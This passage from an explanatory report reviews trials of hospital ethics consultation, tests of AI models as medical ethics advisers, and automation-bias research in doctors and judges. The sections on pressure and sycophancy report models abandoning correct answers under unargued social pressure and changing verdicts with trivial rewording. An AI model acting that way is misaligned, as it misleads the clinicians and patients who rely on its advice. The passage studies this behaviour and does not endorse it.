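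Comparing hospital stays only among patients who died also creates a statistical problem. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but a consultation can then affect who dies. If it leads a family to stop treatment on day three for a man who would otherwise have gone home after a month, he is counted among the patients who died, with a very short stay. The average stay in that group then falls even if nobody else's treatment changed.

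By a rough calculation, extra deaths could explain at most about a third of the reduction in hospital stay among patients who died in the 2003 trial. About five more patients in every hundred died in the consultation group. If all five had died on the day they arrived, the average stay among patients who died would have been about 10.7 days instead of 11.6, but it was actually 8.7.

When the Cochrane reviewers combined the four trials, the risk of death was 10% higher with consultation, with a plausible range from 1% lower to 23% higher. It isn't certain that consultation caused any extra deaths, and none of the trials found a statistically significant difference on its own. But AHRQ was too confident when it wrote that the 2003 result allayed fears that consultation was a pretext for "pulling the plug".

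Whether an increase in deaths would be bad depends on what the patients wanted, because an earlier death may be right for someone who didn't want to live on machines but a terrible mistake for someone who wanted every chance to survive. The trials don't report how often treatment followed patients' wishes, so their death rates aren't enough to judge this.

### What researchers measure

Bell and colleagues found 48 studies of ethics consultation, only four of them randomised trials. The most common type of outcome was quality, measured in 31 studies, which included how satisfied people were with the service and how useful they found it. Process outcomes, such as whether people reached a consensus, were measured in 23 studies, and clinical outcomes in 19. Few studies used validated questionnaires. Health professionals were the main subjects of 29 studies, patients of seven and relatives of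 one, so most of this research reflects the views of staff.

Most people who use ethics consultation find it helpful. *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs* (Au, Couillard and colleagues, 2018) pooled studies in which 383 of 435 people did, although 113 of 431 reported stress or disagreed with the recommendation. In the 2003 trial, 81% of staff agreed with the decision, compared with about 70% of relatives.

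Satisfaction is a poor measure of good advice, however. As Chen and colleagues point out, a doctor may be pleased with a consultation because the ethicist took his side, and a family may be unhappy with an excellent one because they didn't get what they wanted. Length of stay is easy to measure, but a shorter stay is good only if the patient shouldn't have been there longer. Au and colleagues also found shorter ICU stays with consultation, but they doubt that such outcomes reflect the purpose of the service.

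A newer meta-analysis, *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It combined 15 randomised trials with 3,678 patients, but only two, the 2003 trial and Andereck's, tested ethics consultation. The others tested interventions such as family meetings and decision aids. ICU stays were shorter among patients who died, but by only 0.15 standard deviations, which Wang and colleagues think may have no practical importance. The meta-analysis found no change in ICU stays for patients overall, in relatives' depression and anxiety, or in ratings of how well people had communicated and made decisions.

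These ratings don't measure whether a decision was right. Chen and colleagues mentioned an older proposal to judge consultation partly by its "ethicality", but knew of no study that had an instrument for measuring it. Dr. Brody, a member of a hospital ethics committee, told American Medical News (2008) that such a test "assumes you have a yardstick" for a successful resolution, when the committee itself doesn't claim to be certain.

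The trials also didn't test whether staff learn from a consultation, though that should be easier to find out. In Schneiderman's two trials, 250 of 302 staff said the consultation had helped to educate everyone involved, but nobody tested whether they handled later cases better. Four decades of research on human ethicists have produced no trial evidence on whether their advice builds moral skill or replaces it.

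### Responsibility and distress

Some doctors probably ask for a consultation because they don't want to carry the decision alone. *Do we understand the intervention* lists usefulness for sharing responsibility among the outcomes evaluators have studied. But a doctor can find a consultation useful for this and still be just as answerable for the decision. The Cochrane review reports no trial results on whether doctors felt less responsible after a consultation or whether others blamed them less.

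A little evidence suggests that ethicists don't take over the decision. Staff and relatives in the 2003 trial did not feel that the consultant had coerced them, according to Relias Media. But these were self-reports, and people can defer to an expert without feeling pressured.

In Kaohsiung, the adviser sometimes makes part of the formal decision. Two specialists must assess whether a patient's condition is terminal before staff can withdraw treatment, and the doctor who leads the ethics team can be one of them. The clinical team still stops the ventilator. The doctor who treated the patient and the one who confirmed the prognosis therefore share responsibility, and a family that objected could ask each of them to explain what they did.

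Hospitals also hope that consultation will ease moral distress, which staff can feel when they believe they are taking part in wrong or pointless treatment. The Cochrane review found no trial that had measured it. The closest result comes from Schneiderman's trials, in which about 25% of staff and 29% of patients and relatives found the consultation stressful. The usual-care group gave no similar ratings, so the trials cannot show how much of the stress came from the consultation rather than from dealing with a dying patient and a divided family.

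### What a text-based adviser could take over

The Cochrane review divides a consultation into describing the case, defining the conflict, discussing the values at stake and making a recommendation. Software can attempt all four in writing. It could point out that the son is reporting his father's wishes while the daughter is stating her own, summarise hospital policy, list options and draft a note for the chart. Researchers have used written cases to test how well AI systems do this.

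Fact-finding is harder to hand over to a chatbot, because much of what the ethicist needs isn't written down. Only 50 of the 1,150 patients in the Kaohsiung study had an advance directive, and 254 had expressed wishes about care at the end of life. For most of the others, somebody had to ask the relatives what the patient cared about and judge how far to trust their answers. A chatbot can suggest that the doctor ask, but it can't pick up cues in the conversation, such as a daughter going quiet whenever her brother speaks.

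The doctor may also leave an objection out of her description because she has never heard it. In Taipei, nurses made 13 of the 16 requests that involved disagreement among staff. Chen and colleagues suggest that the senior doctors may not have noticed these disagreements or seen them as a problem.

Mediation may be the hardest part of ethics consultation for AI to replace. *Ethics consults: the talking cure*, a commentary for intensive care doctors, describes the consultants as mediators and communication facilitators rather than experts who "told everyone what was right". An ethicist can bring reluctant people together and keep them talking. Software can recommend a meeting and suggest questions, but a person still has to run it.

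Earlier attempts to improve care for dying patients mainly through better information had discouraging results. In *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*, doctors in five US hospitals received estimates of their patients' chances of survival, and a trained nurse talked with the patients, families and staff. Dying patients spent as long in intensive care and on ventilators as before, and many doctors didn't read the estimates. Curtis and colleagues tested a quality-improvement programme in a trial of 12 hospitals and found no improvement in the quality of dying. They concluded that better results would probably require more direct contact with patients and families.

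Direct contact alone isn't enough, since the ethicist in Andereck's trial had plenty of it and had little effect. None of the four trials compared a full consultation with a written recommendation alone, so they don't show how much of any benefit in disputed cases came from the advice and how much from the meeting. If most of it came from the meeting, a chatbot would help the intensive care doctor most by persuading her to meet with both children before she decides.

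## Tests of the advice itself

Researchers can test an AI ethics adviser without a human user by giving it written cases and examining its answers. They have compared the answers with those of experts, asked readers to rate them, and checked whether rewording a case changes them. These tests don't show what a doctor would do with the advice, but advice that is bad or depends on trivial details seems unlikely to improve her decisions.

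### An algorithm trained on ethics cases

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) explains how METHAD, the hospital system built on the four principles of medical ethics, works. Users enter up to twenty values about the patient and a proposed treatment instead of describing the case in words.

The first questions cover the patient's present health and what would probably happen without the treatment. The next questions, about benefit, cover how much the treatment might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely that is, and whether the patient cares more about length or quality of life. The questions about harm are similar, and end with the patient's willingness to take the risk. The user then uses a four-level scale to rate the patient's capacity to decide. If capacity is impaired, METHAD also takes account of any advance directive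 and how well it fits the situation, or of a relative who speaks for the patient and how well that relative knows the patient's wishes. Meier and colleagues left out the fourth principle, justice, because countries disagree too much about how to share out medical resources.

These values go into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network with 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes represent facts about the case, others ideas such as autonomy, and one holds the recommendation. Each connection has a positive or negative weight. For example, full capacity to decide raises the autonomy node, while a likely loss in quality of life lowers the node for avoiding harm. At each step, METHAD multiplies each value entering a node by its connection's weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. That number feeds into the next nodes, and the process repeats until the numbers settle.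 The recommendation node's final value ranges from strong opposition to the treatment near 0 to strong support near 1.

A genetic algorithm found the weights. It started with random sets, kept the ones whose recommendations came closest to the "right" answers, combined them, made a few random changes and repeated the process. Those answers came from 69 cases, mostly in ethics textbooks and casebooks. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a hospital ethics committee would most likely reach.

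Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with different splits. Its answers matched those of the textbooks and ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the new ones. Each test had about 23 new cases, so METHAD got roughly six wrong. The scoring was also crude, because any value of 0.5 or more counted as approval. A 0.55 from METHAD was therefore counted as correct when the ethicists had given 1.0, but a 0.45 was counted as wrong when they had given 0.6.

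METHAD did worst on cases where competent adults refuse life-saving treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood. Its scores for treating them against their will were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In most of the training cases, a safe and very effective treatment was the right choice, and too few included a refusal for the algorithm to learn that a competent patient can turn down even such a treatment. Adding more refusal cases reduced the error, but it was still serious because the law protects a competent patient's right to refuse.

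Meier (2026) says in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that an early version of ChatGPT handled a similar case poorly. Other researchers had asked it about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean that she and her baby may need. ChatGPT repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. Its answer also implied that overriding her refusal for her own sake was morally the same as overriding it for the baby's. Meier thinks only the second could ever be justified. Some ethicists would reject both, so Meier's assessment of the answer also reflects a moral view.

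The son and daughter of the patient on the ventilator disagree, so before METHAD could calculate anything, the doctor would have to decide whose view to enter and how well that person knows what the patient wanted. That would be the hardest step, and after it she would hardly need the algorithm.

### Chatbots, doctors and exams

Chatbots accept a case described in ordinary words, so the doctor could at least tell one about the disagreement. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu (2025) gave 44 invented cases about patient autonomy to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, and compared their yes-or-no answers with the majority view of five doctors. GPT-4o matched the majority view on 27 cases, Llama on 26 and Gemini on 22, or half.

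The models agreed with one another almost as much as the doctors did. On the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the doctors scored 0.77 among themselves and the models 0.73. This suggests that the models shared a way of reading the cases that differed from the doctors'.

Mugu then revised the prompts until the results stopped improving, and each model agreed with the doctors on between 38 and 40 cases. This is weak evidence of how the models would do on new cases, because Mugu tried the revised prompts only on the cases used to revise them. In one of those cases, a teacher has brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery, though not urgently. Asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because delay might harm the girl. With the revised prompt, which asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary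 consent and authority", Gemini pointed out that her parents hadn't agreed, but anyone who knew to ask the question that way would already have spotted the problem.

More recent models do much better on exam questions. Zelenski (2026), in *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on 200 multiple-choice questions on ethics, law and communication from question banks for medical students and trainee orthopaedic surgeons. GPT-4o got 70% right, about the same as the average user of those banks, and Claude got 89%. Zelenski asked each question at least three times. On the 130 general questions, GPT-4o gave inconsistent answers to 21% and Claude to 12%, so a user who asked once would sometimes have got a different answer from the one Zelenski scored.

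An official sample question in the same style is close to the ventilator case. A man is dying of pancreatic cancer. His wife says he recently told her he would never want a ventilator, but his daughter insists on one. The question can have a single correct answer because its writers made the man's wishes recent and specific. In the ventilator case, the intensive care doctor has only a son's account of what his father used to say about machines. A high exam score therefore shows that a model knows the accepted rules, which should help it avoid errors everyone recognises, but not that it can judge a case the rules don't settle.

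The rules also vary between countries, so Claude's score on an American exam is weak evidence of how well it would advise a patient in China. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, with 986 questions about Chinese regulations on reproductive medicine. All of them were poor at citing the rules that supported their answers, and the study concluded that the models were unsafe for counselling patients without supervision.

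Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared models' answers with each other instead of using an answer key. They gave 60 dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and asked each model whether to go ahead with a proposed action. On average, two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Llama approved only 17% of the proposals, while the others approved between 39% and 44%.

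A doctor who consulted two of these models would therefore get conflicting advice on about one case in five, and without an answer key nobody can say which model was right. The typical case was only 18 words long, too short to mention most of what an ethicist would ask about. The models still rated their own certainty fairly high, with medians between 0.75 and 0.95 out of 1.

### Advice that readers prefer

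*The AI Ethicist* (2023), by Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton business school, compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas from his New York Times column, "The Ethicist". Online participants, MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy rated the two sets of advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, the online participants picked GPT-4's advice 60% of the time, while the students and the panel had no clear preference.

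Dillion, Mondal and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025). American participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

In *Attributions Toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate explanations of why various acts were right or wrong. The participants did not know that GPT-4 had written some of the explanations and ordinary people the others. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. They then took the Turing test itself, guessing which explanations came from a computer, and did better than chance, perhaps partly because GPT-4's were better written.

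In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri asked 230 people to judge moral answers from humans and from language models. The participants agreed more with the models' answers overall, but less with any answer they believed a machine had written. Most of these studies hid the source of the advice, so they probably overstate how acceptable AI advice is to people who know where it came from.

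All of this is good evidence that people like the advice, but people can like advice that is wrong. When readers rate advice as "correct", they mostly mean that they agree with it. In the 1950s most white Americans disapproved of interracial marriage, so a panel of them would probably have rated a columnist higher for advising against it.

Readers also know only what the letter says. If the letter writer describes a quarrel with a brother over their mother's house but leaves out his side, an answer can seem wise to every reader and still be unfair to him. A good adviser might have asked for the brother's side first, but a reader who expects an answer may rate that response lower for being evasive.

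Chatbots also write fluently, acknowledge feelings and set out considerations in a tidy order, and readers may take these as signs of good judgment. Approval is a poor guide to the quality of advice even when it comes from people who asked for the advice, as Claude users' thumbs-up ratings showed.

The ratings by the Wharton panel deserve more weight, since academics and clergy who work on ethical decisions should be harder to impress with style. But the panel rated how useful the advice would be to a newspaper's readers, who rarely face urgent decisions about life support. These studies also used GPT-4, GPT-4o and other models that newer ones have replaced. Newer models may write even more persuasively, which would raise their ratings even if their judgment had not improved.

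### The same dilemma told differently

Researchers can check for one kind of mistake without knowing the right answer. A good adviser should treat two descriptions of a case alike if they differ only in ways that don't matter morally, and should take into account any difference that does matter.

In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested the second of these by altering familiar puzzles. In a classic ethics case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. When the researchers changed the story so that the parents agreed to the transfusion, some models still recommended overriding their refusal, apparently because they matched the case to the well-known version and overlooked the parents' consent. A doctor would probably notice such an obvious mistake, but she might miss one in a long and complicated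 case. The models included OpenAI's o1, which is now several generations old.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested changes that shouldn't matter. They took 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another AI model then rewrote each story in several ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged who was to blame. Small edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. That is about how often the models changed their minds when they simply read the same story again.

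Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of the verdicts. In one version the narrator still wrote "I" but without the forum's slang, and in another the story was about "the main person". GPT-4.1 changed its verdict least often of the four models, but still did so in 17% of cases. A different verdict in about one case out of four is hard to justify, because the rewritten stories kept the details that flattered the narrator. Some sensitivity to point of view is still reasonable, since people tend to flatter themselves when they describe their own quarrels, and a careful judge would allow for that.

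In one story, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked him to make her some Earl Grey, and he asked whether she was sure. This upset her, and she felt she couldn't talk to him about it if she became anxious later. The story ends with him asking whether he was wrong to question her decision, and three of the four models returned the verdict that nobody was at fault.

The researchers then replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, and Claude called him "paternalistic", though he had done the same thing in both versions. His confidence in that one sentence is weak evidence that he was pushier than he admits.

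Sycophancy would predict the opposite result, since the narrator was practically asking the models to take his side. Sycophancy may be a bigger problem when nobody asks for a verdict. When the researchers gave the models only the story, as an ordinary user might, the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. Many answers offered sympathy and practical suggestions instead. Another AI model sorted these free-form answers into categories. Human checkers often disagreed about the exact category, but they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame at all. Sorting errors could not easily explain such a large drop. It suggests that tests requiring a verdict make models look stricter than they are with most users.

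Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages, such as descriptions of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before unrelated moral questions. In one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, unpleasant passages reduced the probability of choosing the clearly better action by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant passages reduced it too, so the extra text may simply have confused the model. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was mostly unaffected on two of the three sets of questions, so the Llama result is weak evidence about the chatbots that most people use.

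Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found that newer models such as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always gave the same recommendation when shown the same clinical dilemma again, even where doctors were sharply divided. Giving the same recommendation for an identical description is easier than doing so when another doctor describes the patient in different words.

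### Giving way to pressure

Operators also argue with advice. If the intensive care doctor tells a chatbot that her colleagues all disagree with it, it should reconsider, but it shouldn't give in just because she pushed. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models yield more readily when the pressure is towards the right answer. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, two-option questions with an answer key, then claimed, without argument, that experts or most people favoured one option.

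On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when the claim favoured the right option, and abandoned 32% of their right answers when the claim favoured the wrong one. On moral questions, both rates were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Before any pressure, the models got only 50.3% of the moral questions right, about what they would get by guessing between two options. A model that is guessing has no better grounds for its right answers than for its wrong ones, so it would give up both equally often. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, which is odd for a model that matched human test takers on Zelenski's exam questions. This may be partly because of how the researchers converted the questions to two options. The experiment doesn't show that a model which knows the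 right answer would give it up so easily.

When Kim and Flanigan instructed the models to judge independently of what others think, the models abandoned only 16% of their right moral answers but also corrected only 17% of their wrong ones. The instruction had made them more stubborn in general. A real doctor might also push back with a new fact, such as something the patient told a nurse last week, and an adviser that ignored it would be dangerous. The pressure in this experiment included no facts, so the results can't show how well models respond to good objections.

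### Marking the reasoning

Some tests grade a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. Chiu, Lee and colleagues built one such test, *MoReBench* (2025), from 1,000 moral dilemmas. Professional philosophers wrote criteria for each dilemma, such as whether the answer identifies everyone affected, and an AI judge decides which criteria a model's analysis meets. Even leading models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria.

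Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result is too pessimistic. The philosophers wrote lists of points to look for, while the models wrote essays, and a good essay doesn't include every relevant point. So they asked the models to write lists too, and checked how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered.

| Model | Score for its essay | Share of the philosophers' points in its list |
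|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 86% |

The comparison is fairer, and its results make it hard to argue that leading models don't know which considerations matter. But Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are small, old models, did about as well as GPT-5.4. Either listing moral considerations is easy, or the test is too lenient to separate good lists from mediocre ones. The intensive care doctor could probably list the considerations in her case without help, but her difficulty is deciding how much each should count.

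Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite any that broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria, and the models' average score for their essays rose from 71% to 89%. Some of the original criteria were probably unfair, since they combined several demands in one. But language models had rewritten the criteria used to grade language models, and afterwards the tiny Gemma 3 4B scored almost as well as GPT-5.4. The new criteria may be fairer, or they may just be easier to meet.

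Zhu and Lazar point out that no human has taken the essay test either, so nobody knows whether a philosopher would score above 70%. They also accept that this kind of marking doesn't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons before it. Their study has the advantage of using fairly recent models, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already have stronger successors, and published tests of moral advice lag behind them.

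A dilemma written for a benchmark is also easier than a real one because its author has already picked out the facts that matter. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that language models generally reasoned better than people without training in ethics on standard ethics cases. When the researchers hid the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, several of the models did significantly worse than people. A patient's chart after nineteen days in intensive care is much more like these harder cases. The models tested were older than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

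## Automation bias in experiments and in public decisions

Advice improves decisions only if people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this, mostly with automated warnings, diagnoses and forecasts rather than moral advice. They have found a lot of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong recommendation or to miss a problem that it didn't flag, but also that people often ignore good advice.

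### Mistakes in a simulated cockpit

In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate but that the aid could be wrong.

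The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. It gave no warning for six of them. Students who missed one of these made an error of omission, which means overlooking a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students who obeyed made an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

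*Automation*, Skitka's report on the research for NASA, says that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at another part of the screen. They still did better overall, responding correctly about 89% of the time compared with 84%, because the aid was usually right. Removing it would have prevented the errors it introduced but led to more of the errors students make without it.

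The students guessed that the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain these errors. Errors of commission were more common among students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility for the tasks (a correlation of 0.66). But the students answered that question after the flights, so some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

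In a follow-up, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them exactly how reliable each source was. The students usually chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that students in the earlier simulator experiment had probably never checked the gauges, rather than checking them and believing the automated aid.

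Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this idea in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of research on both kinds of error. They argue that people with several tasks shift their attention away from whatever the machine is handling. If nothing goes wrong, they learn that checking is a waste of time and check less. Some people look at the right instrument but don't take in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice doesn't eliminate it.

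This explanation fits a busy intensive care unit well. A doctor with six other patients might read a chatbot's summary of a case and never open the old clinic letter that contradicts it, even if she doesn't especially trust chatbots.

### The arithmetic of reliance

Whether advice helps overall depends on how often people switch to good advice and how often they switch to bad advice. For questions with two possible answers, the relationship is exact:

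Accuracy with advice = H + a × P(human wrong, adviser right) − b × P(human right, adviser wrong)

H is the share of cases that people would get right without help. The first P is the share in which the person starts out wrong and the adviser is right, and a is how often people switch to the adviser's answer in those cases. The second P is the share in which the person starts out right and the adviser is wrong, and b is how often people give up their correct answer in those cases. A low a means under-reliance, and a high b means over-reliance. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong add no further terms, because with two options the person and the adviser already agree.

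Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, the adviser is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the adviser is right in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of cases, and only the person is right in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. Someone who switches to the adviser's answer in 60% of all disagreements gains 14.4 percentage points of accuracy and loses 8.4, ending up at 76%.

| Adviser's accuracy | a | b | Accuracy with advice (70% without) |
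|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 81.6% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75.2% |

When a and b are equal, the change in accuracy is a times the difference between the adviser's accuracy and the person's. People who can't tell good advice from bad therefore gain only if the adviser is more accurate than they are, and they can't become more accurate than the adviser. Even a less accurate adviser may help people who can tell the difference, as in the last row.

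In practice, people and advisers often find the same cases hard. If the 80% adviser made mistakes only in cases that the person would also get wrong, its advice could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. But it would also correct fewer of the person's mistakes, so someone who accepted every good correction and no bad ones would reach 80%, compared with 94% if the errors were independent.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors in CORA's answers. Doctors who had been wrong switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right, and doctors who had been right switched in 35.4% of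 the cases where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. By the study's counts, though, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had always copied it.

The doctors were more likely to accept CORA's advice, good or bad, when they judged that a citation supported it. When CORA was right and they had been wrong, they switched in 77% of cases with a supportive citation and 34% without one. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases with a supportive citation and 2 of 25 without one. But some doctors may have judged a citation supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

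These calculations work only when a question has a right answer, as a dermatology exam question does. Otherwise, nobody can say whether a switch was a correction or a mistake. The intensive care doctor's question about the ventilator has no agreed answer, so her decision can't be scored this way.

### Doctors who received wrong advice on purpose

CORA was wrong in only 48 of the cases that doctors had got right, a small sample for estimating b. Other researchers have planted errors to study more of these cases.

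*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers offered half the doctors the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six.

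Doctors who saw the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the comparison group, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The comparison group had good advice on the same cases, so part of that difference reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two.

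Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors evidence that could have exposed the error. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 invented patients for an invented disease, one at a time. False labels, supposedly from an AI system, described half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. Whatever their label, 70% of patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who didn't. The doctors learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding whether to give the drug.

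In the first experiment, the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at about 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, since 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors in that experiment still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 instead of zero.

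The labels may have kept doctors from seeing some of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how such patients did without the drug. In the "barely sensitive" group, doctors saw plenty of treated and untreated patients, and their estimate of the drug's effect was almost exactly right.

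Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the labels may have been sensible, because the doctors had never heard of the disease and had no other information about the patients. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a human expert, and an earlier version with members of the public and no mention of AI had produced the same pattern. The experiments therefore show that a confident label can outweigh contrary evidence, but not that a label has especially strong influence when it comes from an AI system.

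Experience seems to give some protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. However, the 30% error rate among those 40 suggestions is high, and the readers weren't making decisions about real patients.

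Researchers can also overstate automation bias if they count every agreement with wrong advice as an instance of it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI model gave pathologists a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists' answers matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those readings, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

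### Ignoring good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, perhaps because a doctor who ignores good advice makes an ordinary human mistake and nobody blames the machine. In a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team, an AI model read chest X-rays better than about three-quarters of them, yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see its output. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which reports Rajpurkar's lecture on the study, the radiologists gave the output too little weight. The AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist wasn't, and did harm when it was uncertain.

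In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. They were examining Barrett's oesophagus, which can lead to cancer, so some of those mistakes would have had serious consequences in practice.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small 2026 study, found that participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw. It contrasts them with 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice of any kind in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which probably explains some of the difference. The same warning to "be careful with AI" could therefore help one group and harm the other. Participants in the 2026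 study reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but often accepted them anyway, so self-reported trust is a poor predictor of whether people follow a system's advice.

### Judges, caseworkers and officials

A judge deciding whether to jail someone before trial has to weigh that person's liberty against the risk that they will commit a crime or miss a court date. Many US courts give judges a score that estimates this risk, but the score doesn't determine how much risk justifies detention. This decision resembles the intensive care doctor's more than a diagnosis does.

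In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider such scores and made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that bail decisions changed noticeably at first, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. If the judges had been prone to automation bias, the law should have had a large and lasting effect.

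In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended release for Black defendants with moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state. The two findings are compatible, because Albright looked at overrides of the recommendation and Stevenson at who stayed in jail. Albright's finding shows that advice that treats two people alike can still lead to different treatment if the person receiving it decides when to follow it.

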